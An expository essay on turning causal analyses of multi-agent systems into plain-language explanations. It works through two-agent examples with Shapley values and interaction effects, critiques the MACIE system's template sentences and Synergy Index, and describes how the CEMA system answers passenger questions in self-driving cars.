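# Explaining the causes of multi-agent behaviour in plain language, and testing whether readers understand

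## What a causal analysis of several agents says, and what a reader needs from it

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, such as a fleet of self-driving cars, the controllers of a power grid, or a team of warehouse robots. An outcome such as a delivery or a collision usually depends on several agents at once, so anyone who wants to know why it happened has to work out what each agent contributed. Causal analysis is a family of methods for doing this. It produces causal findings, which are statements, each with its uncertainty, about what difference an agent, an action or an event made to the outcome.

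These findings come as numbers, graphs and simulated alternatives. Most stakeholders (people with a reason to need the explanation) cannot use them in that form. Examples include an operator deciding whether to restart a robot and a passenger whose car has just swerved. A person or program has to put the findings into words, which can introduce many errors even when the analysis is right. After a few definitions, an example with two agents and a single payoff shows how this can happen.

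### Interventions, counterfactuals and baselines

An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In a group, one agent's actions affect the others' by changing what they observe. When a robot turns into a corridor, for example, the others observe a corridor with a robot in it, and their policies lead them to act differently.

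For this reason, a log of events is not enough to establish what caused what. Suppose deliveries run late on the days when robot 3 takes the long way round. The detour may cause the delay, or a jam in the short corridor may cause both. An analyst can tell these apart with an intervention, which means fixing robot 3's route by hand, overriding its policy, and letting everything else respond as it normally would. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a proposal for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this, do(X = x). The probability of late deliveries given do(detour) generally differs from the share of late deliveries on days when the robot happened to take the detour.

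A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one past case if something had been different. To calculate it, the analyst infers the hidden circumstances of that case from the record, changes the action, and works out what would have followed from that change under the same circumstances.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated example in which a clinician and an AI assistant, both modelled as agents, treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. At step 10 the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The researchers attribute about 37 of these 82 percentage points to the different actions the clinician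 and the AI would have taken in later steps, and about 45 to how the patient's condition would itself have developed differently.

Reporting the 82% as plain fact claims more than the analysis found, because the figure depends on assumptions as well as observations. Suppose a lamp lights half the time, whether or not an agent presses a button. The button may be a dummy, with a hidden coin toss deciding whether the lamp lights. Or the coin may determine what the button does: heads lights the lamp if the agent presses, and tails lights it if the agent doesn't. Trials can't distinguish these mechanisms, because both light the lamp half the time either way. But if the agent pressed and the lamp lit on one occasion, the first mechanism implies that it would have lit without the press, and the second implies that it would not. More generally, Triantafyllou and colleagues state that several causal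 models can fit the same observations and still yield different counterfactuals. They get a single answer by assuming that the hidden sources of chance are independent of one another, and by adding a condition, noise monotonicity, that roughly speaking excludes mechanisms like the second one.

To measure what a whole agent contributed, the analyst must also choose a baseline, which is whatever replaces the agent when it is taken out of a running system. Weinberg mentions a policy that acts at random, one that does nothing, and an earlier policy that performs worse. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tried three substitutes in simulated team games: standing still, random moves, and the moves of another trained agent from the same team. The choice can change the measured contribution. For example, a robot that stands still in a doorway is an obstacle,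 and a team may do worse with it there than with no robot at all.

### Two agents, one payoff

Two agents have a job that is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a complementary pair, the job succeeds only if both agents work, as when two robots lift a table that neither could lift alone. In a redundant pair, it succeeds if at least one works, as when either of two robots can close a valve. The baseline for each agent is being idle. The job's value is v(12) when both agents work, v(1) when only agent 1 works, v(2) when only agent 2 works, and v(none) when neither does.

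| | Complementary pair | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(1) | 0 | 10 |
| v(2) | 0 | 10 |
| v(12) | 10 | 10 |
| Removal effect of each agent | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 5 | 5 |
| Interaction effect | +10 | −10 |

An agent's removal effect is the outcome when all agents work as they did, minus the outcome when that agent is replaced by the baseline. For agent 1 this is v(12) − v(2), which is 10 − 0 = 10 in the complementary pair and 10 − 10 = 0 in the redundant pair. Agent 2's effects are the same by symmetry. Removal effects need not sum to the payoff. Both pairs earned 10, but the effects sum to 20 in the complementary pair and 0 in the redundant pair. Removal effects also depend on the baseline, which here is an idle substitute. In the complementary pair, the effect drops from 10 to 5 if the substitute instead works half the time at random, and to 0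 if it is a spare robot as good as the original.

Analysts who want shares that do sum to the total often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to split a joint payout. Imagine the agents joining the job one after another, note how much the payoff rises when a given agent joins, and average that rise over all possible orders. With two agents there are two orders, so agent 1's value is

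½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(12) − v(2)].

In the complementary pair, the first agent to join adds 0 and the second adds 10. In the redundant pair, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, each agent's contribution is 5 in both pairs. Three agents can join in six orders and ten agents in 3,628,800, so programs sample the orders instead of computing them all. Heuillet and colleagues warn that an agent's Shapley value is not the change that would follow from removing that agent. In their team games, the value is also an average over many episodes, so it cannot explain a single run or action.

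The two pairs come apart in the interaction effect, the part of the joint outcome that the agents' separate effects do not add up to:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

This gives 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +10 for the complementary pair and 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 for the redundant pair. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the difference between v(12) and v(1) + v(2) as the added value of cooperation. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) gives the standard reading of the sign, in which a positive value means the two complement each other, a negative value means they duplicate each other, and zero means they do not interact on average.

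A result in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why the Shapley value cannot capture this difference. With two contributors, each one's Shapley value equals its unique contribution plus half of their synergy (what only the two together can supply) and half of their redundancy (what either could supply alone). Neither agent in the toy example has a unique contribution. The 10 is all synergy in one pair and all redundancy in the other, so each agent's value is 5 in both pairs.

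The interaction effect, too, can miss ways that agents depend on each other. Suppose the same two agents do two jobs, one that needs both of them and one that either can do alone, each paying 10. Then v(1) and v(2) are 10, v(12) is 20 and the interaction effect is 0, just as it would be if each agent earned 10 independently. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies* makes the general objection that the game-theoretic measure is synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel.

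Suppose a manager wants to save electricity by switching one agent off, and she reads in a summary that "each agent contributed half." This correctly describes the Shapley values for both pairs. If her agents are complementary, she loses the entire 10 by switching one off, and if they are redundant, she loses nothing. She needs opposite advice in the two cases but gets the same sentence. Better wording can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of which number to report, and the answer to her question does not follow from 5 and 5.

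### Contrast and selection

People express the difference easily in ordinary speech ("it takes both of them", "either one will do"), which suggests looking at how they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on the subject. It describes the toy example's two structures under older names, using the psychologist Harold Kelley's distinction between outcomes with several necessary causes and outcomes with several sufficient ones.

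Miller puts most stress on the finding that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they expected or had in mind. In his example, "because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that the contrast is often implicit, and that people explain relative to one even when nobody has asked a question.

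A counterfactual changes a cause (agent 2 is off), while a foil is a different outcome (we earned 0, as we did last week). The foil comes from the reader, so a causal analysis can contain thousands of counterfactuals and no foil. A manager who asks why she is running two agents means two rather than one, and the removal effect answers her question. An accountant dividing a bonus wants to know why agent 1 gets 5 rather than 7, and needs the Shapley value. Someone asking why the pair earned 0 one day rather than the usual 10 needs to know which agents failed. One idle agent is enough to explain the loss in the complementary pair, but in the redundant pair both must have failed.

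Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people also ask why-questions about plain facts, without a foil, typically out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal story. If the reader just asks "why?", a program has to guess the foil. Guessing "rather than not" doesn't help, because a full answer would list every cause. Miller suggests taking the normal case as the default, so that "why did this happen?" becomes "why did this happen rather than what usually happens?" That seems sensible for accidents and breakdowns, but it is less obviously right for a manager planning a change, whose foil lies in the future.

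People also pick one or two causes from a long list as the explanation. Miller cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, whose causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a few. People favour abnormal causes over normal ones, so they explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, though both were necessary. They also prefer deliberate actions to accidents of nature.

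An analysis that lists every effect leaves all this work to the reader, and the list grows quickly. Ten agents have 10 removal effects, 45 pairwise interaction effects and 1,024 possible combinations of working and idle agents. Miller argues that extracting a causal chain and displaying it is attribution, which is only part of explaining. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise hold that purely numerical explanations have little use for non-experts, and they base their own system on a psychological model of how people select causes. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a program that answers questions about a robot from a trace of its internal events. The program first leaves some events out, then puts the rest into everyday language.

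Surplus information can tire readers and also make them give too little weight to the facts that matter. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller describes, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions were less extreme in both cases when the description also contained irrelevant facts, apparently because they assumed that everything they had been told was relevant. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. A report that lists forty negligible interaction effects alongside a large one may similarly lead readers to underestimate the large one.

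But the causes people naturally select are not always the ones with the largest effect. Samland and Waldmann, again in Miller's review, described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens. A professor and an assistant each take one, and no pens remain. Although the two acts are alike, participants rated the professor's causal role more than three times as strong as the assistant's. When the outcome was good instead of bad, the rule-breaker's rating was only slightly higher. People seem to interpret "cause" as "responsible". A program that imitates human selection will tend to name the agent that broke a rule. In a complementary pair, where both removal effects are 10, readers could mistake that for a finding about which agent mattered more.

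### Four qualities that come apart

An explanation can therefore be judged in four ways. Fidelity is whether the text matches the findings of the causal analysis, without omissions or additions. Comprehension is whether readers can correctly answer questions whose answers follow from those findings. Perceived quality is how clear, satisfying or convincing readers say the explanation is. Actionability is whether readers choose better actions with the explanation than without it. Researchers can check fidelity by comparing the text with the analysis, but they have to test the other three with readers.

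"Each agent contributed half" is faithful to the causal analysis, and most readers could probably repeat it and say what it means. But as the manager found, it doesn't help them decide what to do.

Suppose the summary for the redundant pair gives the reader the removal effects instead: "Switching off agent 1 would change nothing. Switching off agent 2 would change nothing." Both sentences are true, but she could easily conclude that neither agent is needed, switch off both and lose the 10, which is worse than if she had read nothing. The analysis includes the case with both agents off, where the value is 0, but the summary leaves it out. True sentences can mislead here because readers combine them, and the effect of removing both agents is not the sum of the effects of removing each one.

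A third version is "Agent 1 does the work; agent 2 is dead weight." It is short, gives a single cause and would likely please its readers, but it is false. A manager who believes it switches off agent 2 and loses nothing, so her decision is a good one. Her mistake shows only later, when agent 1 needs repair and she wrongly thinks she has no backup.

Experiments with people support this. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave participants the most accurate picture of the system but required the most effort relative to the benefit. Complete but partly incorrect explanations still improved their picture and seemed more worth the effort, but reduced trust.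 Lombrozo found that people choosing between diagnoses preferred one disease to a combination of several, even when she gave them base rates that made the combination more likely, though the preference was then weaker.

Studies often ask people to rate explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues report that participants rated their system's explanations at least as highly as explanations written by people, and that the explanations had a positive effect on trust in self-driving cars. These results concern perceived quality rather than understanding. A passenger can trust a car more and still be unable to say what it would have done if the other driver had not braked. Only questions she has not already seen answered would reveal this. Miller points out that an explainer who wants trust may be better served by a less likely but more convincing explanation than by the true cause, which conflicts with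 the asker's interest in understanding.

Two sentences would be enough for the manager with the redundant pair: "Either agent earns the full 10 alone. You can switch off one, but not both." For the complementary pair, she could be told, "The job needs both agents. If you switch off either, you earn nothing." These explanations convey the sign of the interaction effect without naming it, and they address the contrast she had in mind. The accountant with a bonus to divide would still need the Shapley values.

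## Scores turned into fixed sentences: the MACIE system

The simplest way to turn a causal finding into a sentence is to use a template, a fixed sentence with blanks that a program fills from the analysis, such as "Agent __ contributed __% to the outcome." The program cannot add anything that isn't in the template or the analysis, and the same numbers always produce the same words. But the person who writes the template decides in advance what the number means, and if that decision is wrong, every report that uses the template repeats the mistake.

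MACIE (Multi-Agent Causal Intelligence Explainer), which Weinberg describes in a single-author preprint from November 2025, generates all of its text from templates. It takes a log of what several agents did, estimates how much each one affected the outcome, and prints a short report. The paper is useful here because it includes both the formulas and the sentences, so readers can check one against the other. The code may differ from the published formulas, so the faults described below are faults in the published method and may not be in the code.

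### From a log to a set of scores

MACIE starts from a history that lists the state of the environment, every agent's action and the reward at each time step. From this it learns a causal model, which consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and an equation that predicts each variable from its causes. In Weinberg's test the equations were random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. They accounted for 62% to 78% of the variation in what they predicted, so everything MACIE calculates from them also contains a fair amount of error.

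Next, the program replaces one agent's whole sequence of actions with a sequence drawn from a baseline policy, and the model simulates how the environment and the other agents respond. Weinberg's baseline picks actions uniformly at random, to represent an agent that has learned nothing. The program repeats this five times per agent, averages the simulated outcomes and subtracts the average from the real outcome. The result is the agent's removal effect, φ. If φ is negative, the team would have done better with a random agent in that agent's place.

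Weinberg calls these simulations counterfactuals, but the algorithm never infers the hidden circumstances of a particular case. Its output is an average effect, which does not show what would have happened in a particular episode.

The program then looks for interactions. For each pair of agents it replaces both at once and computes a synergy score,

σ = Y(all) − Y(all except the pair) − φ₁ − φ₂,

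where Y is the outcome with the named agents working and the rest acting at random. For the team as a whole it computes a Synergy Index,

SI = [Y(all) − S] / max(Y(all), S),

where S is the sum of the solo outcomes. A solo outcome is what the team earns when one agent keeps its policy and all the others act at random.

The program can optionally replace the removal effects with Shapley values, which it estimates from a random sample of coalitions. Finally, it divides each agent's score by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores to get that agent's share, and resamples the history to get a confidence interval.

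### Four templates

MACIE fills four kinds of sentence from these numbers:

- The share sentence tells the reader that an agent "contributed" some percentage "to the outcome", adds whether the impact was positive or negative, and lists the time steps at which "critical actions occurred".
- The emergence sentence appears when the Synergy Index passes a threshold: "Positive emergence detected: collective performance exceeds the sum of individual contributions."
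- The interaction sentence appears for each pair whose synergy score is large enough, and describes the pair as showing either "positive synergy (cooperation)" or "negative synergy (interference)".
- The counterfactual sentence covers only the agent with the largest score. It gives the change in the outcome "without" that agent, with the values before and after.

The share template has no blank for the confidence interval, although the algorithm lists the interval as an input to the text. Readers therefore can't tell how uncertain a figure such as 52% is.

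To find an agent's "critical actions", MACIE flags each time step at which the simulated outcome differs from the real one by more than a set amount. But the simulation replaces all of the agent's actions from the start, so the flagged step may not be the one that caused the difference. If a robot takes a wrong turn at step 2 and the delivery falls behind at step 9, MACIE can flag step 9, even if the robot did nothing important then. MACIE also pools the flagged steps from every simulation, so running more simulations can lengthen the list but never shorten it.

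### What Weinberg tested

Weinberg ran MACIE on 90 episodes from four small simulated environments. In GridWorld, two agents cross a five-by-five grid and earn a bonus if they reach their goals together. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents spread out over three landmarks and lose points for collisions. In Predator-Prey, two predators chase prey, and in Traffic, three agents control traffic lights. The agents followed simple greedy policies of moderate skill.

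| Environment | Episodes | Mean outcome | Agents' scores (φ) | Synergy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 25 | 7.69 | +4.87, +5.33 | −0.099 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 20 | −73.4 | −6.60, −9.41, −10.46 | 0.461 |
| Predator-Prey | 20 | 0.00 | −8.33, +3.33 | −1.000 |
| Traffic | 25 | −4.53 | −1.08, −0.54, −0.71 | 0.335 |

Seven of the ten agents have negative scores. By MACIE's own analysis, most of these agents did worse than chance.

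In the abstract, Weinberg reports "accurate outcome attribution", citing a mean score of 5.07 and a standard deviation below 0.05 across repeated runs. The mean is the average size of the ten scores, and the small deviation shows that the method is repeatable, so neither figure measures accuracy. The GridWorld result comes closest to a test of accuracy, because the more skilled agent got the higher score. Weinberg also reports that the analysis took an average of 0.79 seconds per environment, and compares this with times estimated from published results for four other methods.

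The experiments did not test the sentences on any readers. Weinberg writes that the sentences make the results "actionable for system designers, operators, and end-users", but the experiments did not measure whether these groups could act on them.

### Cooperation and interference change places

The interaction sentence depends on the sign of the synergy score. A positive interaction effect normally means two agents complement each other, and *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) and *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) follow this convention.

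Weinberg's formula subtracts the two agents' removal effects where the standard one subtracts their solo effects. This looks harmless, but a removal effect already contains the interaction. With two agents, written v(12), v(1), v(2) and v(none) as before, the formula becomes

v(12) − v(none) − [v(12) − v(2)] − [v(12) − v(1)] = −[v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)].

This is the interaction effect with its sign reversed. The derivation and the following table are not in the paper. The table applies Weinberg's printed formulas, without the Shapley step, to the earlier job worth 10.

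| Sentence | Complementary pair (both needed) | Redundant pair (either will do) |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Each agent contributed 50% | Each agent contributed 50% |
| Emergence | Index 1.0: "Positive emergence detected" | Index −0.5: no sentence |
| Interaction | Score −10: "negative synergy (interference)" | Score +10: "positive synergy (cooperation)" |
| Counterfactual | Without agent 1, the outcome falls from 10 to 0 | Without agent 1, the outcome stays at 10 |

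If two robots can lift a table only by working together, MACIE would report positive emergence and then say that the robots interfere with each other. It would describe two robots as cooperating when either could close a valve alone. A manager who trusts MACIE's sentence about how the robots interact might separate the first pair and keep paying for both robots in the second.

The agents in the redundant pair get 50% each because both removal effects are 0, and Weinberg's rule gives every agent an equal share when there is no effect to divide. Under the same rule, three agents that had no effect at all would each be described as having "contributed 33.3% to the outcome".

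The reversed sign could be a misprint, but two passages in the paper suggest otherwise. For GridWorld, Weinberg separately reports removal effects of 4.20 and 5.80 and a joint effect of 10.20. Weinberg's formula gives 10.20 − 4.20 − 5.80 = +0.20, whereas the standard interaction effect is −0.20. The paper reports a score of +0.15 and interprets it as a modest benefit from coordination. The score and the effects may come from different runs, but the score's sign matches the printed formula. The discussion section also says that removal effects underestimate agents' contributions when synergy is positive. For the table-lifting robots, removal effects overestimate the contributions, summing to 20 when the job is worth 10.

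### Emergence in a team that did worse

Weinberg's strongest claim about emergence concerns Cooperative Navigation, where the index is 0.461. Weinberg interprets this to mean that the group performed 46% better than the sum of the individual contributions.

The outcome was −73.4, so the index formula has one unknown left, the sum of the solo outcomes. Solving for it (the paper does not) gives about −50.3:

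(−73.4 + 50.3) / (−50.3) ≈ 0.46.

The group scored 23 points worse than the sum. The index comes out positive only because the formula divides one negative number by another, and the program would print that collective performance "exceeds the sum". The same thing happens in Traffic, where the outcome was −4.53 and the implied sum is −3.39. Weinberg describes that result as a reduction in congestion 33.5% more effective than separate control of the intersections. Whenever both quantities are negative, as they are in any game scored mainly by penalties, the printed index has the wrong sign. (These sums assume that Weinberg computed the index from average outcomes.)

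Dividing by the larger magnitude would easily avoid this, and the code may do so. The index for Cooperative Navigation would then imply solo outcomes that sum to about −136, which is worse than the group's −73.4.

That version also miscounts the background, which is the outcome the environment would produce if every agent acted at random. Each solo outcome includes this background, so adding up three solo outcomes counts it three times, while the group outcome includes it only once. Suppose three agents have no effect on anything and the background is −50. The group scores −50, the solo outcomes sum to −150, and the index is (−50 + 150) / 150 = 0.67, which is higher than any team's index in Weinberg's test. If the game awarded points instead of penalties and the background were +50, the same agents would have an index of −0.67.

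The published figures allow a rough correction for this. If the scores in the results table are Shapley values, as the paper indicates, they add up to the difference between the real team's outcome and that of a team acting entirely at random. On that basis, the random team in Cooperative Navigation scored about −47. Three agents with the published scores and no interaction would have solo outcomes summing to about −167 and an index of 0.56, but the reported index is 0.46. For Traffic, the index would be 0.49 without interaction, but the reported index is 0.335. So with magnitudes in the denominator too, the agents in both environments seem to have done worse together than their separate effects would predict. The correction relies on a learned model and rounded averages, and a proper answer would need the original runs.

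The index of −1.000 for Predator-Prey also doesn't establish severe interference between the predators, although Weinberg takes it as evidence of that. Their average outcome was exactly 0, and the formula then returns −1 whenever the solo outcomes sum to a positive number, whether that number is 0.1 or 100.

### Percentages of what?

The share sentence gives each agent's contribution as a percentage of "the outcome", but the program divides by the sum of the agents' absolute scores. In Predator-Prey, the first predator scored −8.33 and the second +3.33, so the first predator's share would be given as 71.4%, even though the outcome was zero. In GridWorld, the 52.3% that agent 2 "contributed" is a share of 10.20, the sum of the two scores, rather than of the 7.69 the team earned. The sum is higher because a random team would have lost about 2.5.

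Weinberg's formula for the shares keeps the minus sign of negative scores, but the results table drops it. All three agents in Cooperative Navigation have negative scores, yet the table lists their shares as 24.9%, 35.5% and 39.5%. In the template, only a short note after the percentage indicates that the agent did harm.

That note is easy to overlook, and the paper itself gets the sign wrong twice. Its discussion section describes all the agents in GridWorld and Traffic as having positive scores, but the three Traffic scores are negative, and an earlier passage correctly notes that random light timing did as well or better. The text also reports that the outcome on Cooperative Navigation improved by 6.60 to 10.46 points when the agents were active, but the table shows that it got worse by those amounts. An operator who sees only "contributed 39.5%", without the numbers the author had, will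 probably miss the sign too.

Other templates handle the sign differently. Heuillet and colleagues offer a sample sentence in which one player's contribution has, on average, an impact of +0.6 on the team's reward. The sentence keeps the sign with the number, uses the game's own units and states that the figure is an average. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes TalkToModel, a program whose template lists the inputs that most influenced a model's prediction. The paper's expanded version gives each input a sentence with its rank and the direction of its influence, but no percentages. Readers learn less about the size of each influence, but they can't misinterpret a percentage of an unspecified whole.

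### "Without agent 2"

Readers are most likely to act on the counterfactual sentence, since it describes what would happen if they removed an agent. That sentence needs the agent's removal effect, which MACIE has already computed. But when the optional Shapley step runs, it replaces the removal effects with Shapley values, and the program uses those to fill in the sentence.

For GridWorld, the sentence would therefore give a drop of 5.33 without agent 2, from 7.69 to 2.36, and Weinberg uses the same figures to describe replacing agent 2. But the removal effect Weinberg reports elsewhere is 5.80, which would leave the team with 1.89. Heuillet and colleagues warn against this mistake of reading a Shapley value as the effect of removing an agent. The gap is small here because the two agents barely interact. For the redundant pair, the Shapley version would predict a loss of 5 from removing one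 agent, when the true loss is 0.

Agent 2 has several figures that a reader could easily mistake for the same measure. It "contributed 52.3%". Weinberg also writes that removing it would reduce the team's performance by 69% (5.33 divided by 7.69), and uses this to argue that designers could train a spare agent. The measured removal effect gives a loss of 75%.

The Shapley values are inconsistent with the removal effects. With two agents, the difference between their Shapley values must equal the difference between their removal effects, since both equal v(2) − v(1). But the removal effects differ by 1.60 and the published Shapley values by 0.47. Given the removal effects and the joint effect of 10.20, the Shapley values should be 4.30 and 5.90. Weinberg reports 4.87 and 5.33 and presents the narrower gap as a fairer division of credit. Separate random runs or sampling error may explain the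 discrepancy. Weinberg sampled 12 to 15 coalitions per environment, but two agents form only four coalitions and three agents only eight, so the program could have evaluated every coalition instead of sampling.

### Would freer wording have helped?

Better prose would not fix most of these faults. If a language model rewrote "negative synergy (interference)", the statement would read more smoothly but still be false.

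Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared fixed templates with a language model's rewording of the same scores. They studied single language models answering questions about a passage, so their results apply to the wording of scores in general, not to teams of agents. An attribution method first picked out the parts of the passage that most influenced an answer. One version of the explanation put the top sentence into a template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences"), another put the top word into a similar template, and a third used a language model to turn the selected material into one concise, fluent sentence.

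To measure how useful the explanations were, Hong and Roth asked a predictor to guess how the model would answer a second question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 1,204 pairs of questions and three models, the sentence template raised the share of exactly correct guesses by 10 to 17 percentage points. The fluent rewrite raised it by about 2 points, and the word template had almost no effect.

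They conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. The rewriter had to fit everything into one short sentence, so it may have dropped details that the template copied in full. The predictor was also a language model, and people may respond to fluency differently. The weak result for the word template still matters for MACIE, because a template helps only if its blanks give the reader enough information, and a bare percentage, like a bare word, gives little.

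*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) studied ways to put attribution scores into words. Human raters preferred text from an instructed language model to every other format, but that text was not reliably faithful to the scores. A developer who chose between templates and free text by asking readers which they preferred would therefore probably pick the less faithful one.

### Checks that should come before readers

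Weinberg concludes that "formal user studies are needed" to find out how good the explanations are and whether different groups of stakeholders can act on them. Such studies are needed, but it is too early to test the current sentences on readers. Several simple checks that require no participants would have caught the faults above.

A developer can first test the system on games small enough to solve by hand. The complementary and redundant pairs take a minute each and show the reversed sign. For a team of agents that do nothing, the system should assign no credit and produce no sentence about emergence.

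Another check is to add the same constant to every outcome. If a game awards 100 extra points whatever the agents do, nobody's contribution has changed, so no sentence about contributions should change. Removal effects and pairwise scores stay the same under this test, but the Synergy Index changes. Subtracting the all-random outcome from the group outcome and from each solo outcome before comparing them fixes this.

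The finished text also needs checking. In a counterfactual sentence, the stated change must equal the difference between the two values in brackets, and the figure must come from a simulation in which that agent was replaced. Sentences in the same report must not contradict each other, as "positive emergence" and "interference" do when they describe the same pair of agents. A program can make these checks if the developer gives it a list of the facts the text should contain.

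Skipping these steps would spoil the user study. A reader who fully understood MACIE's report on Cooperative Navigation would answer that the agents did better as a team, and the researchers scoring comprehension would have to decide whether to mark that answer wrong.

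## Simulated alternatives turned into short answers: the CEMA system

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which Gyevnar and colleagues presented in 2024, responds to a user's question, whereas MACIE prints the same kind of report whether or not anyone has asked one. For example, when a passenger in a self-driving car asks why the car is changing lanes, CEMA answers in a short sentence about the car's aims or the other vehicles. The question specifies which action to explain and sometimes also the foil, as in "Why aren't you going straight?" Gyevnar and colleagues also tested these answers on people.

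### Rewind, simulate, compare

CEMA doesn't learn a causal graph. It needs only a program that can simulate how the traffic might continue from a given moment. In the tests this was IGP2, the planner that drove the simulated car. IGP2 predicts up to three paths for each of the other vehicles and searches for a sequence of manoeuvres that suits its own car. CEMA then works through these steps:

1. It takes the question in a coded form that gives the action, the tense and any negation. Gyevnar and colleagues coded the questions by hand, so they did not test whether a program could interpret a passenger's own words.
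2. It rewinds the record to a moment before the action.
3. It simulates 100 futures from that moment.
4. It marks each future 1 if the action happens again and 0 if it doesn't. It also records the car's rewards, which cover time to the destination, collisions, acceleration forwards and sideways, and whether the car arrived.
5. It compares the futures marked 1 with those marked 0.

IGP2 sometimes gives a possible path a probability near zero, so the path would rarely appear in 100 simulations. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of every path and rescales. If IGP2 gives one of three paths a probability of 1, this lowers it to about 0.85 and raises the other two from 0 to about 0.08 each. The vehicle then takes one of those two paths in about 15 of the 100 simulations.

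The comparison gives two kinds of explanation, which Gyevnar and colleagues take from Aristotle. A teleological explanation gives the goal an action served, such as arriving sooner. A mechanistic explanation gives what brought the action about, here the behaviour of other vehicles.

To find mechanisms, CEMA rewinds to the start of the car's previous action. It splits each simulated future at the moment the queried action began and describes both parts with yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 brakes, stops, turns or is slower than the car. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of the queried action from these features, and each feature's weight is its score.

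Suppose vehicle 1 slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 and in 4 of the other 40. The odds of a lane change are then 9 to 1 if vehicle 1 slows and 1 to 9 if it doesn't. If this is the only feature in the regression, its weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these odds, ln 81 ≈ 4.4. A feature unrelated to the lane change would get a weight near 0.

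To find the aims behind a lane change, CEMA rewinds only to just before it. For each reward, it subtracts the average in the simulated futures without the lane change from the average in those with it, then ranks the rewards by the size of the difference. Gyevnar and colleagues liken this to the average effect of a treatment in a randomised trial. But a trial assigns treatment at random, whereas here the planner chooses when to change lanes, which can distort the comparison.

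For example, suppose that when vehicle 1 slows, the trip takes 22 seconds with a lane change and 28 without. If vehicle 1 doesn't slow, the trip takes 20 seconds either way. Changing lanes never lengthens the trip and often shortens it. Yet with the counts above, the trip averages 21.9 seconds in the futures with a lane change and 21.1 in those without, because the car changes lanes mostly when the traffic ahead is slow. CEMA would report that the lane change increases the time to the goal. The short rewind makes this error less likely, since vehicle 1 has usually begun to slow by the point CEMA rewinds to, and CEMA gave sensible aims in the published scenarios. A developer who applies the method to another domain would still need to check for this error.

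In the last step, a program called SimpleNLG writes the answer by building a grammatical sentence from parts such as a subject and a verb. Gyevnar and colleagues preferred it to a neural language model because they had too little annotated data and because such models can make things up.

### A model of which causes people name

CEMA's ranking is based on the counterfactual effect size model, a theory from psychology. Gyevnar (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations*, recounts that an earlier system, built on a network of linked probabilities, gave explanations that were too high-level, and that several later attempts failed before the group adopted this model.

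Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, use this model to predict which of an event's causes people will single out. They assume that people imagine other ways the event could have gone, favouring ones that are likely and close to what happened. People then name the cause that goes most closely with the outcome across these imagined cases. In simple situations, this closeness is measured as a correlation, but only if nothing influences both the cause and the outcome.

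A parameter s sets how closely the alternatives people imagine resemble what actually happened. In each imagined case, a circumstance keeps its actual value with probability s. Otherwise, its value is drawn at random, weighted by how likely each value was beforehand. The best fit to Quillien and Lucas's experiments was s = 0.73.

In the running example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One ball in ten is coloured in the first box and four in ten in the second. She draws two coloured balls. In the imagined replays, the first ball is coloured with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.76, and the second with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4 ≈ 0.84. The correlation with winning is then 0.75 for the first ball and 0.58 for the second, so the model predicts that people will say Alice won because of the first ball, the rarer one. The two causes here are complementary,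 because Alice needs both balls to win. For redundant causes, where either is enough, the model predicts that people favour the likelier one, and earlier experiments found that they do.

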